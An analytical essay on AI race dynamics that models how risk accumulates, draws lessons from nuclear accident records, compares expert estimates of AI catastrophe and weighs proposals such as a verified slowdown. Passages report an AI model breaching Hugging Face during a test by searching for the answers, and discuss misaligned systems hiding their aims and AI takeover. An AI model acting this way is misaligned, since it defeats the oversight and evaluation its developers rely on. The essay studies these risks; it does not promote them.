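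Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested language models in a game with a different shared danger. Six players each decide over ten rounds how much to pay into a common fund. If the fund misses its target, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's savings. Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four also paid when there was no risk. In this game, however, the danger comes from contributing too little to prevention, speed earns no prize, and the length does not vary.

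Han and colleagues did analyse a shared loss mathematically. When an unsafe player's disaster also wipes out its safe rival, behaviour in short races hardly changes, but unsafe play becomes more common in very long ones. With the payoffs above, players who start safe and then copy their rival do better than unsafe players once p exceeds 25 percent if losses are private, or 50 percent if they are shared. Playing safe is worth less when it doesn't protect a player from a rival's disaster.

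An experiment that separated the two assumptions could keep the payoffs and random ending of the 2026 game, but make both players lose everything in a catastrophe. Each pair would play under one of three rules:

- **Winner's share:** the risk is 60 percent multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe.
- **Winner's total:** each round in which the winner was unsafe adds 0.102 to the cumulative hazard.
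- **Both players' total:** each unsafe round by either player adds 0.051, as in models where every contestant contributes.

If the players tied, the first two rules would use the average of their unsafe rounds. The probabilities of catastrophe would be:

| Choices | Rounds | Winner's share | Winner's total | Both players' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always unsafe | 9 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both always unsafe | 24 | 60% | 91% | 91% |
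| One always unsafe, one always safe | 9 | 60% | 60% | 37% |
| One always unsafe, one always safe | 24 | 60% | 91% | 71% |

Comparing the first two rules would show whether people respond to a hazard that builds up, and comparing the last two would show whether they care who adds to it. The difference between the last two should be clearest among players who are too far behind to catch up. These players can earn more from unsafe rounds without endangering anyone when only the winner's rounds count, but when both players' rounds count, each unsafe round puts everything they have earned at risk.

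To vary the duration, the researchers could lower the chance that a race ends after each round from 20 percent to 5 percent for some pairs, which would raise the average length from nine rounds to 24. They would also have to raise the prize from 100 tokens to about 267. Otherwise the prize would be smaller relative to the length of the race, and people might play more safely for that reason alone. Players should learn whether a catastrophe has happened only at the end, so that catastrophes don't cut some races short.

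To test whether a quick finish is safer, the researchers would also have to add a finish line that players reach sooner by being unsafe, and some hazard in safe rounds. With a line at 12 steps, two safe players need 12 rounds and two unsafe players need eight. Being unsafe would then lower the total risk if an unsafe round were less than 1.5 times as dangerous as a safe one. The researchers could set that ratio above and below 1.5 to see whether people notice.

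## What accident records show about who adds risk and how it builds up

In the nuclear arms race, rivals tried to get ahead of each other while facing a shared danger. No published experiment on AI races seems to combine these two features. The race's accident records help to test some of the models' assumptions about whether contestants other than the eventual winner cause accidents, whether accidents come with time or with new steps, and whether the danger stops when the race does. There is also some evidence from laboratories and AI companies, but much less.

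### Accidents on both sides

The United States built the first atomic bomb and outlasted the Soviet Union, so it won the race by either measure, but Soviet weapons also added to the risk of accidental nuclear war. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the captain thought that a world war might already have started and ordered the torpedo armed before someone talked him down. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, describes this episode alongside several American ones. On the same day, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The fighters that took off from Alaska to escort it home carried nuclear missiles, and only the pilots' discipline controlled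 whether those missiles were used.

Stafford and colleagues point out that early-warning systems on both sides also reported attacks that weren't happening. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a war that begins when one country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in reply. In the model, the risk falls by about a quarter if one country lowers its alert level half the time, and by about half if both do. Each country therefore adds its own share of the hazard, although this result is partly assumed, because the model treats the Russian warning system as equivalent to the American one.

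Adding up the two shares may understate the danger, because one side's mistake can cause the other to make one too. After American computers produced false warnings in 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert and set off a chain reaction. One official would not rule this out, and hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

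Frontier risk doesn't fit nuclear weapons well either. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts which rivalries might lead to a catastrophe that killed at least 10 million people. The experts considered Russia and NATO the most likely source, but spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries, including those on the Korean Peninsula and between India and Pakistan. The median expert thought the risk would rise by half if Iran acquired nuclear weapons. States far behind the leaders, and even new entrants, seem to add a good deal of hazard.

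An old or crude nuclear weapon can still destroy a city. The comparison with AI therefore depends on whether a system some months behind the best one could also cause a catastrophe. If it could, the nuclear record suggests that trailing developers add risk.

### The danger of keeping weapons ready

Many nuclear accidents involved no new technology. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), from the Center for Defense Information, reproduces official summaries of 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. Most of the aircraft accidents happened while crews were transporting weapons or flying on airborne alert, a policy of keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. In 1956, a bomber slid off a runway in England and crashed into a weapons store that held three nuclear bombs. In 1957, a bomb fell out of an aircraft near Albuquerque and took the bomb-bay doors with it. The crew had been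 removing a locking pin, as the rules required, so that they could drop the bomb in an emergency. The bomb's conventional explosives made a crater 25 feet across, but its nuclear material was not inside.

This looks like state hazard, since the weapons already existed and the danger came from keeping them. But the recorded accidents did not occur at a steady rate. The first five on the list all happened in 1950, and the sixth happened in March 1956. If accidents occurred at a constant rate of one a year, roughly the average for the whole period, the probability that a given gap would last that long is only about 0.5 percent. Either the hazard varied or some accidents are missing from the list. The Defense Department admits that reporting rules differed between services in the early years.

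The hazard also depended on what people did with the weapons. The United States ended airborne alert in 1968, partly because crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered radioactive material. This removed one source of accidents without requiring the country to give up any weapons.

False alarms were far more frequent. From 1977 to 1983, American operators held 43 to 255 low-level conferences a year about possible attacks, 999 in total. Six alarms in that period reached the next level.

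Some false alarms nearly reached the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes how Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call one night in November 1979 reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski was going to wake Carter, a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. Software that simulated an attack had got into the live display. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without him aboard. A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980.

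Stafford and colleagues quote an argument by Geist and Lohn that a military technology is riskiest just after it provides a new capability, in what they call a "break-in period". A false alarm in 1960 fits this description. The American missile-warning radars were still new when one of them picked up echoes from the moon and signaled an attack. But the United States began linking its warning systems into a network in 1972, and the alarm that woke Brzezinski came seven years later. Those years of experience had not made the network safe, perhaps because a complicated system has more ways to fail than its operators can discover in a few years.

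### Castle Bravo and the danger of a new step

The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test is a clearer case of step hazard. On 1 March 1954, the United States set off its first dry-fuel hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the planners expected 6 megatons and got 15. Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013), a history for the US Defense Department, reports that the fallout exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. Castle Bravo was the only American nuclear test that caused prompt harm to civilians.

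The designers had miscalculated how the fuel would behave, so storing the bomb for another year would not have changed its yield. More research before the test might have revealed the mistake, but it is hard to know because the details of the miscalculation were still secret sixty years later. So the test shows that a new step can be dangerous in itself, but not that hurrying made it more dangerous.

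Precautions depended on the same faulty expectations. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the navy had drawn to keep spies away rather than to protect health. The navy then made the area ten times as large. In 1961, the Soviet Union tested a bomb more than three times as powerful as Bravo, but it produced much less fallout because the fireball never touched the ground. A bigger step need not do more harm if the people taking it know what to avoid.

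The accident also led India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, to call for a halt to testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within two months, arguing that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use a halt to catch up by breaking the agreement. The country leading this race had caused the accident and also had the most to lose from stopping.

Bravo also shows that calculated risks can be wrong. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would cancel the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls this degree of precision "pure fantasy" because physicists can have the wrong model, as they did for Bravo in 1954.

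### From false alarms to an annual risk

No nuclear war has followed a false alarm, so anyone who wants an annual probability has to build it from other evidence. Barrett and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would have to occur. In the American system, an alarm from one type of sensor leads operators to confer. If a second type of sensor agrees, they hold a higher-level conference, and if the threat still looks real, the president has to decide whether to launch missiles before the incoming ones arrive. The annual rate of accidental war is then

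Σ (rate of each type of alarm × probability that every later safeguard fails)

The sum covers both countries and includes terrorist attacks that one might mistake for a strike by the other. Across thousands of combinations of plausible inputs, the average result is 2 percent a year and the median is 0.9 percent. The results vary widely, with 90 percent falling between 0.02 and 7 percent.

The main difficulty is estimating the chance that a safeguard fails when it has effectively never failed. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability as equally likely and then take account of the safe outcomes. After n alarms without a failure, the expected chance of failure at the next alarm is 1/(n + 2). If serious alarms arrive x times a year for t years, the estimated rate of failures is therefore

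x/(xt + 2)

At a rate of six alarms every seven years from 1975 to 2012, the estimated chance that one of a country's alarms reaches its president is 2.5 percent a year. Halving the number of alarms lowers the estimate only to 2.3 percent, because fewer alarms also mean the safeguards have passed fewer tests. The estimate depends mostly on how many years have passed without a failure, and less on the detailed alarm record.

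The model also suggests that the hazard is concentrated in crises. It assumes that a crisis between the two countries occurs about once every 38 years and lasts about three weeks. The countries therefore spend less than 0.2 percent of the time in crisis, but crises account for about half of the average risk. This makes a day of crisis several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day, and gives each crisis roughly a one-in-three chance of ending in war. President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban crisis between one in three and even, but his national security adviser put them at one in 100.

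If AI hazards behave the same way, the length of a race may matter less than the number of tense periods in it. A long, relaxed race could then be safer than a short, hostile one, even if every contestant adds hazard all the time.

Hellman uses a shorter method to estimate the annual risk of war. A risk of 10 percent a year seems too high, because the chance of avoiding war for sixty years would be less than one in 500. A risk of 0.1 percent seems too low, because it implies that present policies could continue for about a thousand years, on average, before a war. He therefore estimates the risk at about 1 percent a year, with a range of 0.3 to 3 percent.

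The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, the chance of going sixty years without one is 55 percent. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, the chance is 94 percent. The absence of a war, taken alone, therefore slightly favours the lower figure. Hellman rejects that figure because of the known close calls, and reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he has asked informally agree with him.

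Some surveys give lower figures. Williams and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters. The table shows these as annual rates, along with some of the earlier surveys that Williams and colleagues list.

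| Estimate | Event | Annual risk | Risk over 50 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, average | War between the US and Russia after a false alarm | 2% | 64% |
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | 1% | 39% |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% | 29% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% | 67% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 0.11% | 5% |
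| 110 experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 12% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 2% |

The estimates differ partly because the questions differed. Most of the experts in the 2005 survey who expected an attack thought terrorists would carry it out, which has little to do with an arms race. But a war between the United States and Russia after a false alarm would probably also count as a catastrophe in the 2024 survey, and the experts' rate for all such catastrophes is an eighth of the fault-tree model's average for this one cause. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, distinguish 14 ways a nuclear war could start, so a total covering all of them would have to be higher still. Specialists who have had decades to study a hazard can disagree about its size by a factor of ten or more.

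### What remained after the Cold War

The nuclear race between the superpowers had no decisive finish. Russia and the United States both kept vast arsenals after the Soviet Union broke up. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them were on missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

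The state hazard therefore continued. Hellman counts sixty years, up to 2020, in which each superpower could destroy the other. If the risk had been a steady 1 percent a year, the years from 1960 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 would have added 0.31 to the cumulative hazard, and the 35 years since would have added 0.35. The risk was not steady, and Hellman thinks it peaked in 1962. But even if it has averaged only half as much since 1991, more than a third of the total has built up since the race supposedly ended.

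Accidents also continued. The United States mistakenly sent parts of nuclear missiles to Taiwan in 2006 and moved nuclear-armed cruise missiles between two air force bases in 2007. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, about half of the average risk comes from false alarms in calm periods. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm periods lowers the average to 1 percent a year.

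Step hazard was easier to stop, at least for a while. The outcry over the Bravo test helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned such tests. The treaty did nothing about false alarms, because the warning systems and missiles stayed in service.

New steps have since become more common again. Kristensen and Korda report that all nine nuclear-armed countries are strengthening their arsenals, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. Russia's new Sarmat missile has failed in most of its test flights, and one failure in 2025 badly damaged the launch site. Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile failed catastrophically several times before making a longer flight in October 2025.

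Countries can lower the annual risk of nuclear war while keeping their weapons. If American and Russian submarines stayed far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm. Barrett and colleagues calculate that this would cut the median risk from 0.9 percent a year to 0.3 percent, or to 0.5 percent if only one country did it. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought six measures, including better communication between leaders in a crisis, would together halve the risk of catastrophe.

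### Escapes from laboratories

Dangerous pathogens are perhaps a closer parallel to AI than bombs, because pathogens can spread without anyone deciding to use them. Pathogen escapes from Soviet biological weapons laboratories showed that a competitor in a race can cause accidents without winning or deploying anything.

Accident records alone don't provide a rate. Calculating one also requires knowing how many laboratories were operating and for how long. Analysts can then express the risk per laboratory-year (one laboratory operating for one year) and use the formula for a race of fixed length to calculate the probability of at least one escape.

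Suppose, for illustration, that there is one escape for every 500 laboratory-years. A single laboratory would have a 2 percent chance of an escape in ten years, and fifty laboratories would have a 63 percent chance of at least one escape among them in the same period. If one escape in 100 led to a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic from the fifty laboratories would be about 1 percent. When this chance is small, it is proportional to the number of laboratory-years, the escape rate and the chance that an escape leads to a pandemic, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the result about tenfold.

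A record with no escapes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If fifty laboratories operated for four years, or 200 laboratory-years, they would still have a 5 percent chance of no escapes at a true rate of 1.5 escapes per 100 laboratory-years, more than seven times the rate in the example. Weapons laboratories also work in secret, so they may not report their escapes.

### Incidents at AI companies

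OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is the AI incident most relevant to these questions. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project discusses it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It happened during a test, when the model searched for the answers, so neither customer misuse nor a deliberate release caused it.

Testing new models is part of developing them, so one could classify the breach as step hazard. But a developer may run the same model through thousands of tests, and each run is another opportunity for an escape, so that part of the danger builds up with use. A single incident can't show which kind of hazard matters more. Kokotajlo says the breach combined types of behaviour that people had already seen separately, which suggests that the hazard did not suddenly appear with this one model.

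OpenAI is one of the leading developers, so the breach shows that a company near the front can cause an accident before the race ends. It doesn't show whether trailing companies are safer or more careless. Comparing them would require counting incidents at each company and allowing for how many systems it runs, how powerful they are, and how much it discloses. If a leader had four serious incidents in a year and reported three, while a trailing company had eight and reported two, the public record would make the more careful company look worse. Independent inspectors who used the same definition of an incident at every company would reduce this problem.

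### Missing accidents and missing readers

Even the American nuclear record, one of the best available, took decades to assemble. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, trace how the official list of weapon accidents grew from 17 in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980. They note that it still omits four accidents during missile launches at Johnston Island in 1962, although the Defense Department told the press about at least two of them at the time. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study which found that at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Most of these incidents were presumably minor, and some may have involved several weapons, but the gap between this figure and the official list shows how much a count depends on the definition of an accident.

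The most alarming events may take longest to emerge. Americans learned about the nuclear torpedoes on the Soviet submarines forty years after the Cuban crisis. A careful analyst with access to every American document in early 1963 would have underestimated the danger. Someone studying AI incidents today could make the same mistake, especially if companies hide failures or don't notice them.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about large accidents from small ones. None of the 32 weapon accidents caused a nuclear explosion. If each had carried a 10 percent chance of one, the chance of no explosion in all 32 would have been only 3 percent, so the true chance per accident was probably lower. At 5 percent each, the chance of no explosion would have been 19 percent, which is not especially low. In several cases the nuclear material was not in the bomb, so those accidents provide almost no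 evidence about the risk.

Even an accidental nuclear explosion might be weak evidence about the risk of war. The median respondent in the survey by Williams and colleagues would not have changed their forecast of a catastrophe after one. False alarms are better evidence, because a war by mistake would begin with one. The equivalent for AI would be incidents in which a system escapes control, as in the Hugging Face breach, rather than ones in which it gives bad advice. But Kokotajlo warns that a capable, misaligned system might hide its intentions until it no longer needed to. Records of visible incidents would then omit the most important failures.

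Finally, only survivors can study the record. Hellman acknowledges that if people have been lucky, as the former defence secretary Robert McNamara believed, even a risk of 10 percent a year may be worth reconsidering. The fewer people a catastrophe would leave alive, the more survival distorts the evidence. Suppose the risk of nuclear war had been 10 percent a year for sixty years. If a war left half of humanity alive, only about 0.4 percent of the people who might look back on those years would find that there had been no war. If it left one person in a hundred alive, about 15 percent would. If it left nobody alive, everyone who looked back would find that there had been no war, whatever the risk had been.

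Some might conclude that a clean record is no evidence about the risk of catastrophes that kill everyone. Others might reply that it is some evidence of low risk, since survival was much more likely if the risk was low. The disagreement matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because many people who worry about AI fear human extinction, while a nuclear war would probably leave survivors to record it.

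Counts of close calls have a milder version of the same bias. If dangerous crises arise at random and each has a probability q of killing everyone, the rate survivors observe is on average 1 − q times the true rate. For a minor false alarm, q is tiny and the count is almost right. If a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, survivors would on average see only two-thirds as many such crises as they should expect in future.

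## Expert estimates and the proposals built on them

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so estimates of the danger rest mostly on judgement. They range from about 5 percent to 75 percent, partly because some people estimate the risk from an unrestrained race in the next few years, and others the risk from AI over a much longer period.

### How long the dangerous stretch may last

AI Futures Project defines the stretch as beginning when a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. In August 2026, team members' median dates for this milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. The forecasters' median estimates of the time from then to expert-level AI range from 9 to 18 months, but Gan reports that one of them sees a 10 percent chance that the stretch lasts more than 3.6 years, and another sees a 10 percent chance that it lasts more than 15.5 years.

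These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* states this assumption explicitly. Before then, the forecasters had not made clear whether they were allowing for government intervention. The figures therefore describe how long a race would last if nobody restrained it.

Much of the uncertainty is about whether progress in AI research will speed up further progress. Once AI writes all the code, progress depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Better AI has better taste, which helps produce better AI, but good ideas also get harder to find. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) estimates how long AI would take to double its boost to research, and then to double it again, if only its taste improved. With median values, each doubling takes 20 percent longer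 than the one before. In 38 percent of simulations each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17 percent it takes at least 30 percent less.

If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 20 percent longer than the one before, five doublings take about 22 months. If each instead takes 30 percent less time, any number of doublings fits into 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 months, until some other limit slows progress. The full model also includes growth in computing power, which speeds up the slower cases. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within a year and a 60 percent chance within three years. Superintelligence is a later milestone than expert-level AI, so these figures don't conflict with the medians of 9 to 18 months.

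The AI evaluator METR considers this model too sensitive to some of its inputs. One of its 33 parameters could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs how the model extrapolates METR's own measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative with eight parameters. Its median date for AI to do more than 99 percent of AI research and development is late 2032, assuming growth continues at early 2026 rates. AI Futures Project has since come to rely less on METR's task-length measurements and more on how much AI speeds up programmers.

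In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also excludes tasks without clear goals, where progress may be slower.

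METR's estimate measures speed and does not directly measure risk. If capability in general advanced twice as fast, the state hazard at each level would halve, other things being equal. The time for safety research would also halve, although AI could offset this by speeding up that research too.

### What the risk figures are conditional on

In AI Futures Project's worked example, from which Gan took the 75 and 40 percent figures, the catastrophe is an irreversible AI takeover. The 40 percent figure also assumes that the United States stays ahead of China while the US government limits each company's risk to an average of roughly 1 percent a month.

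That limit still allows a high total risk. Three companies at 1 percent a month each add 0.03 to the cumulative hazard every month and reach a 40 percent risk after 17 months, about as long as the full-speed race. If the regulation stretched the race to 30 months, the same limit would allow a 59 percent risk. To keep the total at 40 percent, the government would have to lower the limit to about 0.6 percent a month. A monthly limit controls the hazard rate but not the length of the race, so regulators also need a limit on the total risk.

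AI Futures Project itself calls a risk of 1 percent a month enormously high. It points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the event would be far worse.

Even the event is hard to define. A takeover could count as irreversible when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or only when more than a billion people have died. Two assessors who expect the same future could report different risks if they use different definitions.

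Gan compares the 75 percent figure with several others. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also gave 75 percent, for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, gave 25 percent in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project told 80,000 Hours that losing control was more likely than not under current race conditions. He put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments followed Plan A, the approach his team prefers.

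| Estimate | Probability | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, full speed | 75% | An unrestrained 18-month race |
| Greenblatt | 75% | A takeoff with almost no safety effort |
| AI Futures Project, regulated | 40% | Limits on each company's risk, with the US ahead of China |
| Samotsvety | 25% | No particular kind of race, any time before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo | About 15% | The US and China carry out Plan A |
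| Surveys of AI researchers | 5–10% | No particular kind of race |

Averaging these numbers would make little sense, because the same person could accept both the 75 percent and the 25 percent. For example, they might believe there is a one-in-three chance of an unrestrained race this century and almost no danger otherwise.

The surveyed researchers also had longer periods in mind. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks was 2047, or 2116 under a different definition of the milestone. A researcher who expects decades of preparation could reasonably give a low estimate of the risk and still think an 18-month race in 2028 would be very dangerous.

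### The case for a long, verified slowdown

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The team puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

Kokotajlo's main argument for a delay this long is that making AI safe will probably require developers to stop more than once on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to repeat some training with a different design. Tests might not show when this is necessary, because a capable system might hide its aims. He thinks a few months would not be enough, and even a decade might not be if only humans did the research. But a very large number of trustworthy expert-level AIs might finish the work in a few years. The plan is therefore to reach that level, stop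 there, and have the AIs work on alignment.

Neither country would have to trust the other, because they would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The team calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

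Both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability until the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, and then hold it there. Companies would also have to publish their AI research, which would help safety researchers and make cheating easier to spot. Around 2040, before superintelligence was developed, governments would give control over things like nuclear weapons to AIs they were confident were aligned, so that no human could break the peace.

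This plan stops the most dangerous steps, but it leaves expert-level AIs in use for years, so its risk depends almost entirely on how well people can contain them. Kokotajlo's 15 percent, spread evenly over ten years, is a hazard of about 0.14 percent a month, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a month in the 18-month race. If Plan A reduced the monthly hazard only to a tenth of the race's, the risk over ten years would be 60 percent.

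Alexander explains why the team doesn't recommend waiting even longer. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, a secret project would eventually succeed, and better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI possible on equipment that is easy to hide. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, would accumulate in the meantime. He thinks these problems limit any delay to decades.

One commenter on the team's announcement objected that publishing AI research could give everyone an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what researchers may tell one another. A member of the team replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if governments had the will. The scenario also includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which the team considers a serious proposal and perhaps a better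 one.

### Dry tinder

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, makes a different objection, that a failed slowdown could be worse than none. Plan A holds back software while companies keep installing chips. Forethought compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With C times as much computing power, the explosion is therefore faster by a factor of

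5^(log₁₀ C), or about C^0.7

If the agreement broke down in 2033, this factor would be 25, and an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the factor would be about 600, and the same explosion would take less than a day. A country that cheated could also start using all the published algorithms that the agreement had banned. With so little time to respond, each side might be tempted to cheat first.

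Plan A would let either side destroy the other's new chips. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its data centres in Canada, where the rival could bomb them without killing many people or starting a war. The chips would also need regular coded permission from the rival to keep running. Kokotajlo's team calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

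Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors in Gan's two-country model have months to catch cheating, but here a delay of a few days could be too long. The victim might also decide not to retaliate. Suppose China caught the United States cheating in 2040. Destroying the data centres on both sides would cut China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth, because only chips from before the agreement would survive. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy America's new chip factories and robots and accept the loss of its own. By then, these factories and robots would make up most of both economies. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval, which would make it more credible but seems dangerous.

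How much the tinder matters depends on how speed affects risk. If all the danger came from time spent with each system, an explosion 25 times as fast would be 25 times safer. The objection therefore assumes that rushing is itself dangerous, which seems likely when the explosion takes two weeks instead of a year. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's cases, doubling the speed raises the cumulative hazard by 41 percent. If each doubling had the same effect, going 25 times as fast would multiply the hazard by five.

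However, a race that resumed in 2033 would begin with three more years of safety research. To cancel a fivefold increase, that research would have to remove 80 percent of the hazard, or about 4.4 percent a month, roughly half the rate Gan assumes in the baseline. If doubling the speed doubled the cumulative hazard, the research would have to remove 8.6 percent a month, slightly more than Gan assumes. A failed slowdown could therefore leave the world either safer or less safe than an immediate race would, depending on quantities that nobody has measured.

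Forethought accepts that people who are very pessimistic about the race should worry less about an agreement collapsing. If racing now carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, a lasting agreement 15 percent and a failed one 100 percent, the agreement is worth making unless its chance of failure is above about 70 percent. If the risks are instead 10, 3 and 50 percent, perhaps because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion anyway, the agreement is worth making only if its chance of failure is below about 15 percent.

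Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. This would leave fewer chips available to fuel a sudden burst of progress, and governments could add chips later more easily than they could destroy existing ones. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards beginning with software, and it still supports the basic idea of slowing down.

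### The case for finishing quickly

The same worry about unused chips once supported an argument for building AGI soon. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said many of its staff thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, meaning AGI would arrive early but then improve gradually. An early arrival would leave less spare computing power to drive a sudden leap, and OpenAI also thought it would make coordination easier. A slow takeoff would give people time to learn from each system.

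Kokotajlo has some sympathy with the part about computing power, and suspects that if AGI took much longer to arrive, the takeoff would be extremely fast. But in his team's 2025 simulations, takeoff tended to be faster when coding was automated early. Each doubling of AI's boost to research took at least 30 percent less time than the last in 17 percent of all runs, and in 35 percent of the runs that automated coding in 2027. This is probably because AI that is very good at speeding up research both brings forward the automation of coding and shortens the takeoff that follows.

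OpenAI also assumed that the supply of chips grows while developers wait. Rendall and colleagues note that AI progress itself attracts investment in AI companies and hardware. Hurrying can therefore add to the chip build-up it is supposed to avoid.

A second argument is that a leader needs a margin over its rivals to have time to be careful. Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that having a two-year lead rather than a two-month one could determine whether there is time to make superintelligence safe. On this view, the United States should race ahead now and use some of its lead to work on safety at the most dangerous point. Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and deploy it slowly is similar, though he gives it for a world without rivals.

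The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months and, like Gan, thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. A leader could therefore spend up to a year on safety. But if followers copy the leader, racing doesn't necessarily lengthen the lead. American companies can't yet protect their systems from a determined foreign government, so China might obtain a superhuman AI soon after the United States built one. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it matters.

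The third argument is that an early finish ends everyone's exposure to accidents by the trailing companies. In AI Futures Project's full-speed example, each company adds about 0.026 to the cumulative hazard in an average month. If the leader finished six months sooner and its two rivals then stopped, the world would avoid about 0.31 of cumulative hazard from them. The leader could hurry enough to raise its own hazard by that amount, or about two-thirds, without making the world less safe. This is probably the best reason to hurry if every company is dangerous and the winner can stop the others.

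Many people in American politics want to win the AI race for other reasons. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues reply that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. A country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI might also attack first. They don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, so an American sprint could provoke it into racing.

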